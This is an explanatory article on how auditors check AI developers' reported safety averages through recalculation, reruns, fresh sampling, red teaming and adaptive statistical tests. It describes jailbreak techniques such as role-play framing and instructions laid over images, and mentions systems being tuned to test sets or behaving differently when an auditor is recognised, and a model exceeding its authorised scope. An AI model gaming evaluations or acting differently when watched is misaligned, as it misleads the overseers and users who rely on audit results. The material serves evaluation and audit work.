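# How auditors test AI systems directly to check a company's reported average results

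## What direct testing adds to an audit

In an audit, a qualified outsider examines an organisation's records, activities and claims, then tells other people how far they can trust those claims. The best-known kind is the yearly audit of a company's accounts. Investors and lenders can read the accounts but cannot inspect the warehouse or the bank statements, so they rely on an auditor who can. Outsiders are in much the same position with the figures AI companies now publish, such as how often a chatbot refuses a dangerous request or answers a medical question correctly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists users, policymakers, investors and insurers among the people who need a way to verify such claims. It also says outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own claims, since a company measuring its own failure rate gains when the rate is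 low. Most buyers of an AI product lack the staff to examine it themselves, and one audit that they can all read spares each of them that work.

An auditor provides assurance, meaning evidence-based confidence that a stated figure is accurate or that a company meets a standard. The auditor can get that evidence either by examining how the company produces and reviews the figure or by checking the figure itself. Direct testing of an AI system, in which the auditor sends it inputs and examines the outputs, is a way to check the figure itself.

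### Two kinds of evidence

The terms "test of controls" and "substantive procedure" come from financial auditing. The UK's Financial Reporting Council defines both in *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 330 (Revised July 2017)* (2022), its edition of a standard written by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. A test of controls evaluates how well controls work "in preventing, or detecting and correcting, material misstatements". A control is anything a company does to keep its figures right, such as having a second person sign off a payment, and a misstatement is material if it is large enough to matter to someone relying on the figure. A substantive procedure is "designed to detect material misstatements at the assertion level", meaning errors in a particular claim, such as that a customer owes a certain sum, rather than weaknesses in the process behind it.

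Substantive procedures are either tests of details, which examine individual items, or analytical procedures, which compare a figure with what related data would suggest. Putting requests to an AI system and scoring the answers is a test of details, with each request and its answer as an item. Comparing a reported failure rate with the volume of user complaints would be an analytical procedure. Accountants usually call both "substantive testing", but the phrase has no settled meaning in AI auditing, so readers may need to check whether a writer is using it in the accountants' sense.

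Auditing warehouse stock illustrates the difference between the two kinds of evidence. Under the FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 501* (2009), an older edition of the standard that covers stock, the auditor attends the company's physical count whenever the stock is material. The auditor reads management's counting instructions and tests that control by watching staff follow them. The auditor also inspects the goods and counts some of them to test the ledger, tracing items from the records to the shelves to find stock that exists only on paper, and from the shelves to the records to find stock that nobody wrote down. The same visit can supply either kind of evidence, depending on what the auditor planned to learn and what work the auditor did there.

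Tests of controls and direct tests of figures cannot replace each other. If the auditor finds a wrong figure, that is evidence against the controls that should have caught it. But the FRC states in ISA 330 that a correct figure is not evidence that the controls work. The company may have been lucky. Good controls don't guarantee correct figures either, so the FRC requires some substantive work on every material item in the accounts, however low the auditor judges the risk to be. Its reasons are that the auditor may misjudge the risk and that managers can override controls.

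That rule may not last. The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) are open for comment until December 15, 2026. According to a consultation paper from Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), the drafts would drop the blanket requirement. Auditors could then rely on tests of controls alone, but only if the inherent risk of error is not towards the higher end, the auditor has not classed the risk as significant, and the controls reduce it to an acceptably low level. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of the fourth quarter of 2027 for the final text, so the existing rule still applies for now.

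Even the new drafts would let a financial auditor skip checking a figure only under certain conditions. A safety figure for a new kind of product, from a testing process with a short track record, seems unlikely to meet them. That is a better argument for direct testing in AI audits than the claim that financial audits always include it, which is likely to get weaker.

### Three depths of checking

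In a hypothetical example, a developer reports that its deployed assistant gave a harmful answer to 60 of 2,000 harmful requests, or 3.0%. "Deployed" means the assistant as users receive it, including the model, its instructions, its filters and any routing of requests to different models.

An auditor who tested only the controls at this invented developer would look for evidence that a second person reviewed the scoring, that staff recorded which version of the assistant they tested, and that nobody could edit the results afterwards. Even if all these controls worked, the 3.0% could still be wrong, for instance because the 2,000 requests were unusually easy to refuse. The auditor can check the figure itself at three levels of depth.

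The shallowest test is to recalculate the figure from the company's logs. The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 500* (2025) defines recalculation as checking the mathematical accuracy of documents or records. The auditor obtains the file of requests, answers and labels, counts the answers labelled "harmful" and divides by the total. This catches arithmetic errors, duplicate rows and wrong denominators, and sometimes exclusions. Suppose the invented developer's file held 2,400 requests, but staff had set aside 400 as invalid, 30 of which had drawn harmful answers. Including those 400 would raise the harmful rate from 3% (60 in 2,000) to 3.75% (90 in 2,400), and the auditor would have to decide whether the exclusions were justified. If the developer had deleted the 400 rows before handing over the file, recalculation would not reveal them. For this reason, the FRC requires auditors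 who use information from the company to evaluate whether it is reliable enough for the purpose, which can mean getting separate evidence that it is accurate and complete.

The auditor can also read the answers in the log. Rereading the 60 labeled "harmful" can only show that the reported rate is too high. To find out whether it is too low, the auditor has to read some of the 1,940 answers that passed. If the invented developer's graders missed harm in 2% of those, about 39 answers, the true count would be 99 and the rate nearly 5%. Financial auditors face the same problem with unpaid bills. As the FRC points out, checking the bills in the ledger doesn't help an auditor who suspects that a company has understated what it owes. The auditor has to look at later payments and suppliers' statements to find the missing bills.

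A log records a past test, so it contains no evidence about how the assistant behaves now or how it responds to requests the developer never tried.

One level down, the auditor reruns the company's test. Accountants call this reperformance, which the FRC defines as the auditor's independent execution of procedures or controls that the company first performed as part of its internal control. The term stretches a little when applied to a safety test, since developers may not think of such a test as internal control, but the auditor can still use the method by running the same 2,000 requests again with the same settings and scoring rules. The rerun is a test of controls if its purpose is to check whether the developer's testing procedure works as documented, and substantive testing if its purpose is to check whether the 3.0% figure is accurate. One rerun can serve both purposes (auditors call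 this a dual-purpose test) as long as the auditor designs and evaluates it separately for each.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most capable AI models, calls reruns "replication testing". Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) reports that they often reveal subtle problems: mistakes in how the developer implemented the test, surprising sensitivity to small changes of wording, biases in the scoring, and effects of settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. The assessor may need a near-identical version of the model and complete documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rubric, and the Forum concedes that this is often hard to achieve. Assessors therefore tend to rerun only the results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold that would trigger a decision.

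A rerun of the invented test would probably not produce exactly 60 harmful answers again, because the same request can get a different answer on a second try. A count of 55 or 66 would be unremarkable. In financial audits, the FRC lets auditors expect an automated control, such as payroll software that calculates tax, to work consistently until someone changes the software or its data, so testing it more times may be unnecessary. AI auditors can't expect the same consistency, because an assistant that refuses a request today may answer it tomorrow even if its software hasn't changed.

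The more serious weakness of a rerun is that it repeats any flaws in the original test, such as requests that were too easy. If the invented developer had trained its assistant on the test requests, or adjusted its filters until they blocked enough of them, the rerun would match the published 3.0% even though users with new requests got harmful answers more often. Agreement is good evidence that the developer reported its own test accurately, but much weaker evidence about how the assistant handles other requests.

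In the most thorough kind of audit, the auditor tests the deployed system on inputs that the auditor chose. Using the developer's definition of a harmful request, the auditor draws up a new set of requests, sends them to the version of the assistant that users get, and scores the answers. An auditor who reads the original 2,000 requests might suspect that they were too easy, but needs new requests to measure how much that changed the reported figure. New requests also expose any tuning to the original test. Because the auditor tests the live product, the results also reflect any differences between it and the laboratory version. Rerunning the developer's test captures those differences only if the developer lets the auditor run it on the live product.

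The FRC rates evidence that the auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly or by inference, though it warns that such generalisations have important exceptions. It also cautions that watching staff carry out a procedure shows only how they did it at that moment, and that being watched may change how they do it. Both cautions apply to testing an AI system directly, since a developer that can recognise the auditor's account could treat it differently while the test is under way.

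Testing with fresh requests is the deepest check, but it doesn't make the others redundant. Suppose fresh requests to the invented assistant drew harmful answers 5% of the time. The requests might be harder than the developer's, the assistant might have changed since the original test, or the auditor might be scoring more strictly. The log and the rerun help to distinguish these explanations. Even if the fresh result were a reassuring 3.1%, the log could still be full of errors that happen to cancel out. A fresh test also covers only a sample of the kind of requests the claim describes, so it may well miss a rare and very damaging answer. Finding such answers is the purpose of red teaming, a deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail.

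Brundage and colleagues make a broader objection, that testing models and systems in isolation cannot verify all of a company's safety and security claims, because risk also depends on how the company governs itself, how it protects its systems and what it runs only internally. This seems right for audits of whole companies. The objection is weaker against a test of one average for one product, and the 3.0% is presented only as such an average.

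### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors offer two standard levels of assurance, neither of which amounts to certainty. An audit of accounts provides the higher level, reasonable assurance. According to the FRC, an auditor reaches it by collecting enough good evidence to reduce audit risk, roughly the chance of approving accounts that are materially wrong, to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts a larger remaining chance of error. ISAE 3000, the IAASB's standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial information, provides for both levels, which makes it the natural starting point for a figure about an AI system.

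The wording of the conclusion shows whether the auditor is giving reasonable or limited assurance. With reasonable assurance, the auditor of the invented developer would write something like "in our opinion, the reported rate of 3.0% is fairly stated in all material respects". With limited assurance, the wording would be closer to "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the reported rate is materially misstated". The second conclusion is much weaker, but the two are easy to confuse on a quick reading.

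Neither degree corresponds to one of the three depths. The FRC separates the quantity of evidence from its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability, and cautions that more evidence may not make up for poor evidence. Ten reruns of the invented developer's test would give a very precise result, but only for the same 2,000 requests. By recalculating the 3.0% figure and testing the controls over the log, an auditor could perhaps give reasonable assurance that the developer had calculated it correctly. Reasonable assurance about what the assistant does when people use it would be hard to defend on that basis. Asking the company's staff provides even weaker evidence, and the FRC says that inquiry alone does not ordinarily provide enough evidence that a material misstatement is absent. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale for AI companies, with four AI Assurance Levels, on which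 the auditor takes less on trust at each higher level.

### Confirmation and robustness

People who commission tests of AI systems often use the Frontier Model Forum's categories instead of the accountants' ones, and the two sets do not match exactly. The Forum sorts outside assessments by function. In a confirmatory assessment, the outsider examines how the developer carried out its own assessment and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. This can take the form of replication, methodology review or holistic review. In a methodology review, the assessor asks whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure (a quiz on pathogens might measure general microbiology and be a poor measure of the ability to build a weapon). In a holistic review, the assessor follows the developer's reasoning from test results to safety conclusion and looks for gaps. In a robustness assessment, the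 outsider examines safety claims by methods different from the developer's, either with an open-ended assessment of the outsider's own design or by adversarial testing, which means attacking the safeguards as a malicious user would. The third category, supplementation, covers experts who provide skills or capacity the developer lacks, and it has little to do with checking claims.

Recalculating a figure and rerunning a test are both confirmatory, although the Forum does not mention recalculation by name. Testing with fresh inputs is harder to classify. The auditor's aim is confirmatory, to find out whether a figure the developer has published is right, but the Forum classifies tests by method, and this method is independent, so the test falls under robustness. However, "open-ended" describes it poorly. The Forum's examples of open-ended work are METR, which has its own task suites for measuring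 whether models can do AI research autonomously, and Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models scheme against their users or developers. Both set out to learn something that the developer may not have measured. The auditor checking the invented 3.0% has much less freedom and must use the developer's definitions of "harmful request" and "harmful answer", because other definitions would test a different figure.

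An audit report may describe a "confirmatory assessment", in the Frontier Model Forum's sense, that is thorough and competent but uses only inputs the developer picked. The sources lean different ways on whether that is enough. The Forum, which describes its members' practices and says it does not intend to set a standard, has developers bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to be informative. It suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from dangerous thresholds. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define metrics and criteria themselves, not just validate the company's chosen approach. Their position is safer for checking a reported average, except that the auditor should keep the developer's definition of the average, because the test is of the developer's claim. The auditor should still choose the inputs and run and score the test.

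## How confirming an average differs from red teaming

Red teams and auditors who test an AI system with fresh inputs both send it requests and judge the answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the ability to adapt inputs to the system being tested as a key advantage of red teams. An auditor who wants to confirm an average cannot adapt inputs in this way.

The table compares the two tasks for the invented developer, whose assistant gave harmful answers to 60 of 2,000 harmful requests, or 3.0%.

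| | Confirming the average | Red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the rate of harmful answers, over all the requests the claim covers, close to 3.0%? | Can anyone get a harmful answer out of this assistant, and how? |
| Choice of inputs | At random from the requests the claim covers | By judgement, following up whatever looked weak |
| When the tester stops | At a number, or by a rule, that the auditor set beforehand | When the time or money runs out, or the team has found enough |
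| Statistic | An estimated rate with a margin of error | A list of failures, sometimes with an attack success rate |
| What follows | Roughly how often such requests lead to harm | That these particular failures can happen |

The right-hand column simplifies red teaming, which varies in practice. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, points out that some red teams look for unforeseen harms while others check whether particular safeguards are adequate. Checking safeguards may call for specialists with set definitions and protocols, and can be fairly close to an audit test. Open-ended red teaming is less similar. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, write that red teaming "is not safety benchmarking" because new capabilities may bring new kinds of harm, while a benchmark (a standard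 set of test inputs) measures harms that somebody has already defined.

A Microsoft red team tested a model that accepts images as well as text. The model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the testers laid malicious instructions over an image. The developer needs to know this, but the finding includes no rate and can't be used to estimate how often ordinary use leads to a harmful answer.

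### Why a successful attack does not refute the 3.0%

Suppose a red team reports that it got a harmful answer from the invented assistant within 100 attempts. It is tempting to conclude that the 3.0% was too low. But if each request independently has a 3% chance of drawing a harmful answer, the chance that all 100 answers are harmless is 0.97^100, or just under 5%. The chance of at least one harmful answer is therefore

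1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 95%.

If a system's average failure rate is 3.0%, a red team picking requests at random has a better than even chance of finding a failure within 23 attempts, and will almost always find one given enough attempts. So anyone who believes the 3.0% figure should expect a red team to succeed.

Red teams also tend to try the same request many times and count one harmful answer as a success, so the success rate depends partly on the number of tries. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine a published comparison of two jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's refusals), in which the first scored 89% and the second 31%. The first had 392 tries at each request and the second had one. With 392 tries, a request that works only 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of working at least once.

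Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 supposedly harmful prompts from another study, which had reported 31% success on Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model, with one try per prompt. They sent the same prompts unaltered, 50 times each, with the randomness of the model's answers set high, and reached 83%. They used a different grader, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but going from 31% to roughly 83% took no clever attack.

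The effect of retries depends on how harmful answers are spread across requests, which an average doesn't show. If 60 of the invented developer's 2,000 requests always draw a harmful answer and the rest never do, then even with 50 tries each, only 3% of the requests would draw one. If every request instead has a 3% chance of drawing a harmful answer on each try, about 78% would draw at least one in 50 tries. The reported average is 3% in both cases. Before comparing a red team's percentage with a reported average, an auditor should find out how many tries each request got.

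### Why chosen prompts cannot estimate the average

Even with one try per request, the failure rate on prompts that a tester picked because the system seemed likely to fail on them does not estimate the average. Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 invented requests were framed as role-play ("you are a chemist in a novel") and 40 of those drew harmful answers. The other 1,900 drew 20, so the average failure rate is 3%. A red team notices that role-play works and spends 80 of its 100 attempts on it. If the underlying rates are the same, it should expect about 32 harmful answers, almost all from role-play, and it may report a failure rate of 32%.

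Both figures are correct. The 32% depends on the mix of requests the red team chose, and would have been 40% if the team had tried only role-play. More attempts wouldn't help, because 10,000 in the same proportions would give a very precise estimate of the rate for that mix, rather than of the company's average.

An attack success rate can still be a sound measurement. Chouldechova and colleagues treat it as an estimate of a probability, which requires testers to specify the distribution of attack goals, what counts as success and the conditions of the attacks. The result is an average over attackers' goals, so it bears on the hypothetical 3.0% only if the developer's claim was about requests of that kind.

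### What a confirmed average leaves open

Suppose the auditor of the invented assistant draws 2,000 fresh requests at random and finds that close to 3.0% of the answers are harmful. None of the harmful answers contains usable instructions for building a weapon. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show exactly how rare such answers are.

Surgeons have faced the same question about complications they have never seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a rule they take from the statistician Hanley. If an event has probability p, the chance of not seeing it in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still compatible with seeing none, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

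(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is above about 30.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. They thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to call an operation the method of choice based on one such series.

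For the invented assistant, the limit is 3/2,000, or 0.15%. If its users sent a million harmful requests a year, up to 1,500 answers with weapon instructions would be compatible with the auditor's clean result. The limit is higher for a smaller group. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, people who monitor drug safety use the rule for patients of a particular age or sex, with n as the number of patients in that group. If only 100 of the auditor's requests were role-play, the limit for role-play would be 3%. The rule assumes independent draws from the population, so a red team can't apply it to prompts it selected by hand.

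How much a clean result is worth therefore depends on how rare the harm is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's research arm, calculates that 299 clean prompts are enough to rule out a 1% rate with 95% confidence. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, is larger than that. Kaur also calculates that 520 clean prompts favour a harm rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1, which is strong evidence, but favour 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1. For sufficiently rare harms, Kaur thinks the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

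When a red team finds nothing, the result is hard to interpret, which limits red teaming as a way to check a reported average. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly when a team has limited access or resources. The outcome can also depend on the team's members, their instructions and how many rounds of attack they run.

Kaur gives the example of a red-teaming campaign that would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it fails to break a system, that result favours safety by 9 to 1. A passive benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts without a failure to supply as much evidence about a harm that occurs once in 1,000 requests. But if the campaign would also break 90% of safe systems, failing to break a system is no evidence either way. Kaur chose these percentages for illustration, and an auditor will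 rarely know the real ones.

### Adaptive auditing

So far the choice has been between a random sample and a free search. Testing is expensive when human experts have to score the answers, so practitioners often use just 10 to 50 cases, pick each one based on earlier results and stop when they feel they have seen enough. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) examine which conclusions are statistically valid after such a search.

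Red teamers can choose difficult cases and stop whenever they like, but these freedoms rule out a conclusion about the average. Estimating an average requires a known relationship between the sample and the population, and that relationship is lost when a tester favors difficult cases. Stopping at will causes a separate problem. A p-value measures how surprising the results would be if the claim under test were true, and many researchers reject a claim when its p-value falls below 5%. A tester who recalculates an ordinary p-value after every answer will eventually see it fall below 5%, even when the claim is true.

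Zhou and colleagues test two other hypotheses, which they call "dueling". Both concern a failure mode, which they define as a group of inputs that makes up at least a minimum share of the population (5% in their experiments) and on which the system's average score falls below a threshold.

- **The model's null hypothesis** is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it means concluding that the system has a weak spot of that size.
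- **The auditor's null hypothesis** is that the auditor's way of searching will find a failure mode within a budget of m observations, and will keep picking failing groups from then on. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit.

The auditor accumulates evidence as if betting against the system. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money, picks a suspicious group, draws a random input from it and scores the answer. In the simplest version, the auditor then multiplies the money by the probability of that score if the group's success rate were some way below the threshold, divided by its probability if the success rate were exactly at the threshold.

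Suppose the threshold is 85% correct and the auditor bets on 70%. A wrong answer multiplies the auditor's money by 0.30/0.15, which is 2, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.70/0.85, or about 0.82. If the group is right 85% of the time, the auditor can expect no profit, because 0.15 × 2 + 0.85 × (0.70/0.85) = 1. If the group is right only half the time, the money typically grows by more than a quarter with each answer and passes 20 times the starting amount after about a dozen answers.

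If the acceptable rate of false alarms is 5%, the auditor stops and declares a failure mode once the bets have turned one unit into 20. In general, this threshold is 1 divided by the acceptable rate. In a game with no expected profit, a player has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units from one, regardless of how they bet or when they stop. This result, called Ville's inequality, allows the auditor to follow hunches and stop at any time without raising the false alarm rate above 5%.

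The auditor may pick any group but must draw the inputs at random within it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor who writes the inputs, or has a model generate them, is testing the system on whatever that process tends to produce. The weak spot the auditor finds may then be smaller than the minimum share.

Passing an audit takes longer than failing one. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of the auditor's hypothesis can do better than its false-alarm rate before the budget runs out, because the search might still succeed until then. They also prove that if the search strategy is sure to home in on a failure mode whenever one exists, the two hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget grows, so passing would mean that the system has no failure mode. If the search strategy is weak, passing means very little. Zhou and colleagues connect this with a warning in *Red-Teaming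 for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

Zhou and colleagues first experimented with GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. They simulated which answers were right so they could plant a weakness in chemistry and control its size. The auditor was a program that used each scored answer to decide where to look next, up to a maximum of 250 answers. It detected the weakness substantially more often than sampling plans set in advance. Under those plans, the flawed system often passed the audit, a result they call mathematically correct but easy to misread as proof of robustness. An auditor who knew the weak spot from the start could finish in 15 to 25 answers.

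The second experiment is closer to an auditor's work. A hospital system extracted 28 categories of social information, such as housing problems and drug use, from 81 clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, with a range of 58% to 100% across categories. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold at 83%, and 11 categories fell below it. Without being given the accuracy of each category, the auditing program learned to concentrate on the weak ones. The best version of the test most often rejected the claim that the system was robust, and it needed the fewest notes to do so. One auditor could therefore correctly confirm the 88% average while another correctly failed the same system for its weak categories.

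The method looks promising for finding weak spots, but it has not been tested much yet. All the auditors in the experiments were programs, and Zhou and colleagues leave tests with human auditors to future work. The 5% minimum also excludes the rare, severe failures that people worry about most in AI systems. To check the invented developer's 3.0%, the auditor still needs a random sample.

### A pilot that kept the tasks apart

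The AI Verify Foundation, a Singapore body that promotes AI testing, has published a case from an assurance pilot in which the testers ran the tasks separately. A multinational insurer had a public chatbot that gave road-safety advice, drawing on a document of about 200 pages. The testing firm, Verify-AI, could see only the chatbot's final answers. It did three kinds of test:

| Test | Inputs | Main measures |
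|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | 10,000 ordinary questions generated from the document | Agreement with the document, correct citation, refusal rate |
| Stress testing | 100,000 questions about safe driving that the document might not cover | The same, broken down by type of failure |
| Red teaming | 50,000 adversarial prompts, some refined on stand-in models that Verify-AI trained to imitate the chatbot | Attack success rate |

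Pooling the results would have been a mistake. Only about 6% of the 160,000 questions were ordinary, so a combined failure rate would have depended mostly on how many hard questions Verify-AI chose to send. Keeping the measures separate within the benchmark also showed that many of the "errors" in the accuracy scores were refusals of reasonable questions, which the insurer would fix quite differently from false advice.

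Even the benchmark doesn't show how often real users get a good answer. Verify-AI generated the questions from the chatbot's own source document to test the chatbot under ideal conditions, but users may ask about other things or phrase their questions badly. Verify-AI also ran the tests in a staging environment, a copy set up for testing, rather than on the public website. A careful auditor would describe the result as an average over questions that the document answers.

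### When one task should feed the other

If a developer claims that its system never does something, red teaming is the right test. One reproducible failure refutes the claim, however the team found it and however many attempts it took. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof". The auditor only has to check that the request falls within the claim and that the answer counts as a failure. No number of clean attempts can prove "never", because the upper bound on the failure rate after n clean attempts, 3/n, shrinks as n grows but doesn't reach zero. The invented developer has already conceded a 3.0% failure rate, so the auditor learns nothing new about its claim from one more harmful answer.

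An auditor can also use red-team findings to decide which groups of inputs to sample separately. Bogen says exploratory work can help in choosing targets for further study, but notes that critics fault such work for lacking sound statistical sampling. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their red team helps define new categories of harm and build new probes for measuring them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends pairing red teaming with a wider programme of testing and evaluation.

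In the invented case, the auditor could use the red team's discovery about role-play to draw separate random samples of role-play requests and all other requests, then weight each group's failure rate by its share of the total. If role-play makes up 5% of requests and fails 40% of the time, and the rest fail about 1.05% of the time, the average is 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 1.05%, or 3.0%. The auditor can then check the reported average and also give a separate rate for role-play, where the system fails more often. If nobody knows how common role-play is, the auditor can report the 40% but can't work out the average from the two rates.

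Auditors should leave the red team's prompts out of both samples. Adding them would raise the rate for reasons unrelated to the claim. If the developer has already seen the prompts, they could instead lower the rate, because the developer may have blocked those exact wordings without fixing the underlying weakness.

The records behind an average can also help a red team. A red team that read the 60 harmful answers in the invented developer's log would soon notice that 40 involved role-play, and could spend its time finding out how dangerous those answers can get.

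## Turning the reported result into a claim that can be tested

An auditor can't draw a random sample of harmful requests until someone decides which requests count as harmful. The invented developer reports that its assistant gave a harmful answer to 3.0% of harmful requests, but it doesn't specify how it defined them or what it decided on several other choices its staff must have made when they ran the test. Two careful auditors could fill these gaps differently and get 2% and 7%, and neither result would show whether the developer's figure was right.

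Before running any tests, the auditor needs to establish the target population (all the inputs the average is supposed to cover), the exact system and its settings, the number of attempts at each input, the scoring rule, the way of averaging the attempts, and the date. The developer should supply these in writing, because an auditor who guesses them may test a different claim from the one the developer made.

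### What the developer has to specify

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of statistical guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes two meanings of a model's accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on one fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions, and its margin of error is larger because a different selection of questions might have been easier or harder. The invented developer's 60 in 2,000 could be either. Auditors can check it as a claim about those 2,000 requests just by rerunning them, but to check it as a claim about harmful requests in general, they need new requests and a description of the population those requests come from.

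The mix of requests in that population can change the result considerably. Because the invented assistant is weak on role-play, an auditor who assumes that role-play makes up 10% of harmful requests will get about 4.9%, compared with 3.0% for a 5% share. The result also depends on whether the rate is calculated over harmful requests or all requests. If only one request in 100 is harmful, and ordinary requests never draw a harmful answer, 3.0% of harmful requests becomes 0.03% of all requests.

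The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, has published an official checklist for the system and its settings in *Best Practice* (2026). The guidance covers automated tests of what models can do, not refusal tests, but most of the settings apply to both. Testers should record the model version, the temperature, the reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before it answers), whether the safeguards were on, and which company served the model. The provider matters because different companies can run the same model with different limits on conversation length, or at lower numerical precision to save computing power, and its abilities may differ materially as a result.

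For a figure about harmful behaviour, the most important setting is probably the safeguards. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra with results from a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Astra did so in 0% of cases. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases "without production safeguards". Since that phrase describes only Sol's result, an auditor would have to ask whether Astra's safeguards were on. If they were, some of the improvement might come from the safeguards rather than the model.

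The number of attempts per request affects the measured rate, as it does in red teaming. A tester who sends each request twice and counts it as a failure if either answer is harmful could raise the invented 3.0% to as much as 5.9%. Some testers may allow retries without realising it, for instance when their software automatically resends a request after an empty reply.

Testers who deliberately send each request several times have to choose how to combine the results. Suppose an auditor sends 2,000 requests to the invented assistant five times each. Forty requests produce a harmful answer every time, 100 produce one once, and the other 1,860 never do. The three rates below all come from these 10,000 answers.

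| How the auditor averages | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all answers that are harmful | 300 of 10,000 | 3.0% |
| Share of requests where most of the five answers are harmful | 40 of 2,000 | 2.0% |
| Share of requests with at least one harmful answer | 140 of 2,000 | 7.0% |

The first rate fits a claim about how often users get harmful answers, and the last fits a claim about what a persistent user could get. Testers often call the last kind of measure "pass@k", where k is the number of attempts. The International Network advises evaluators to document which method they use because the method changes what they are measuring.

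Scoring rules differ most often on borderline answers. If 30 of the hypothetical assistant's answers open with a refusal and then outline the forbidden method, a strict auditor will add them to the 60 and report 4.5%, while a lenient one will report 3.0%. The International Network allows testers some freedom in how they prompt different models, depending on what they want to learn, but says that scoring criteria and graders should always be comparable.

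Finally, the claim needs a date, because both the system and the published figure can change. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for Astra and found that five figures had changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations carry a few percentage points of noise, depending on the model version, the surrounding software and the run. An auditor should therefore save a dated copy of the claim and record the system's version.

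### How much published claims leave out

Auditors will rarely find all of this in a public document. *From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, ICML 2026) examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers. It used a custom six-field rubric to judge whether an outsider could reproduce each claim from the information released with it. Only 21% of the claims (about 13) were directly verifiable. The main reasons for failure were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to the context in which the developer ran the test.

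The 21% comes from a small proof of concept, and it doesn't mean the other 79% of claims were false. An auditor under contract could also ask the developer for the missing details, which Chaudhury's test did not allow. Better drafting would fix the ambiguous wording and incomplete procedures, but solving the access problem requires the developer's cooperation.

A larger ICML study, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, found a similar but milder result. It rated 412 claims from 68 model cards (the information sheets developers publish with their models) and 24 reports from HELM, a public benchmarking project. On a three-point scale, 38.1% were well supported and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Only 26.3% of safety claims were well supported, the lowest share of any category. The two studies used different scales and documents, so the gap between 21% and 38% doesn't mean much. Both found that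 most published claims are not ready for an outsider to check.

Samadi (2026) proposes a checklist for developers and auditors in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*. Samadi thinks a reader should be able to identify a safety claim's subject, its scope, the threat it addresses, the threshold for judging the evidence, the evidence itself, and the decision that depends on it. This is a good list for a claim such as "the model is safe to release". For an average, the auditor would have to add the number of attempts and the method of averaging.

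Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, focus on the audit report rather than the developer's claim. They want every report to justify its choices of method, state its assumptions and admit its limitations. An audit card would then cover six subjects:

- **Who the auditors are:** their expertise and background.
- **What they evaluated:** the scope and purpose, whether they will repeat the work, and what would make the findings obsolete, such as further training of the model.
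- **How they evaluated it:** the set-up, and how to interpret the scores.
- **Access and resources:** how far they could see into the system, whether its safeguards were on, and how much time, money and computing power they had.
- **Integrity:** who chose the auditors and who paid them.
- **Review:** who checked the work independently, and how readers can get mistakes corrected.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on how much they disclosed about each subject, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity. The scores don't measure the quality of the testing, and many of the reports came from developers describing their own work. Even so, a reader would usually have learned roughly what the test was, but not whether the safeguards were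 on or who had paid for the testing.

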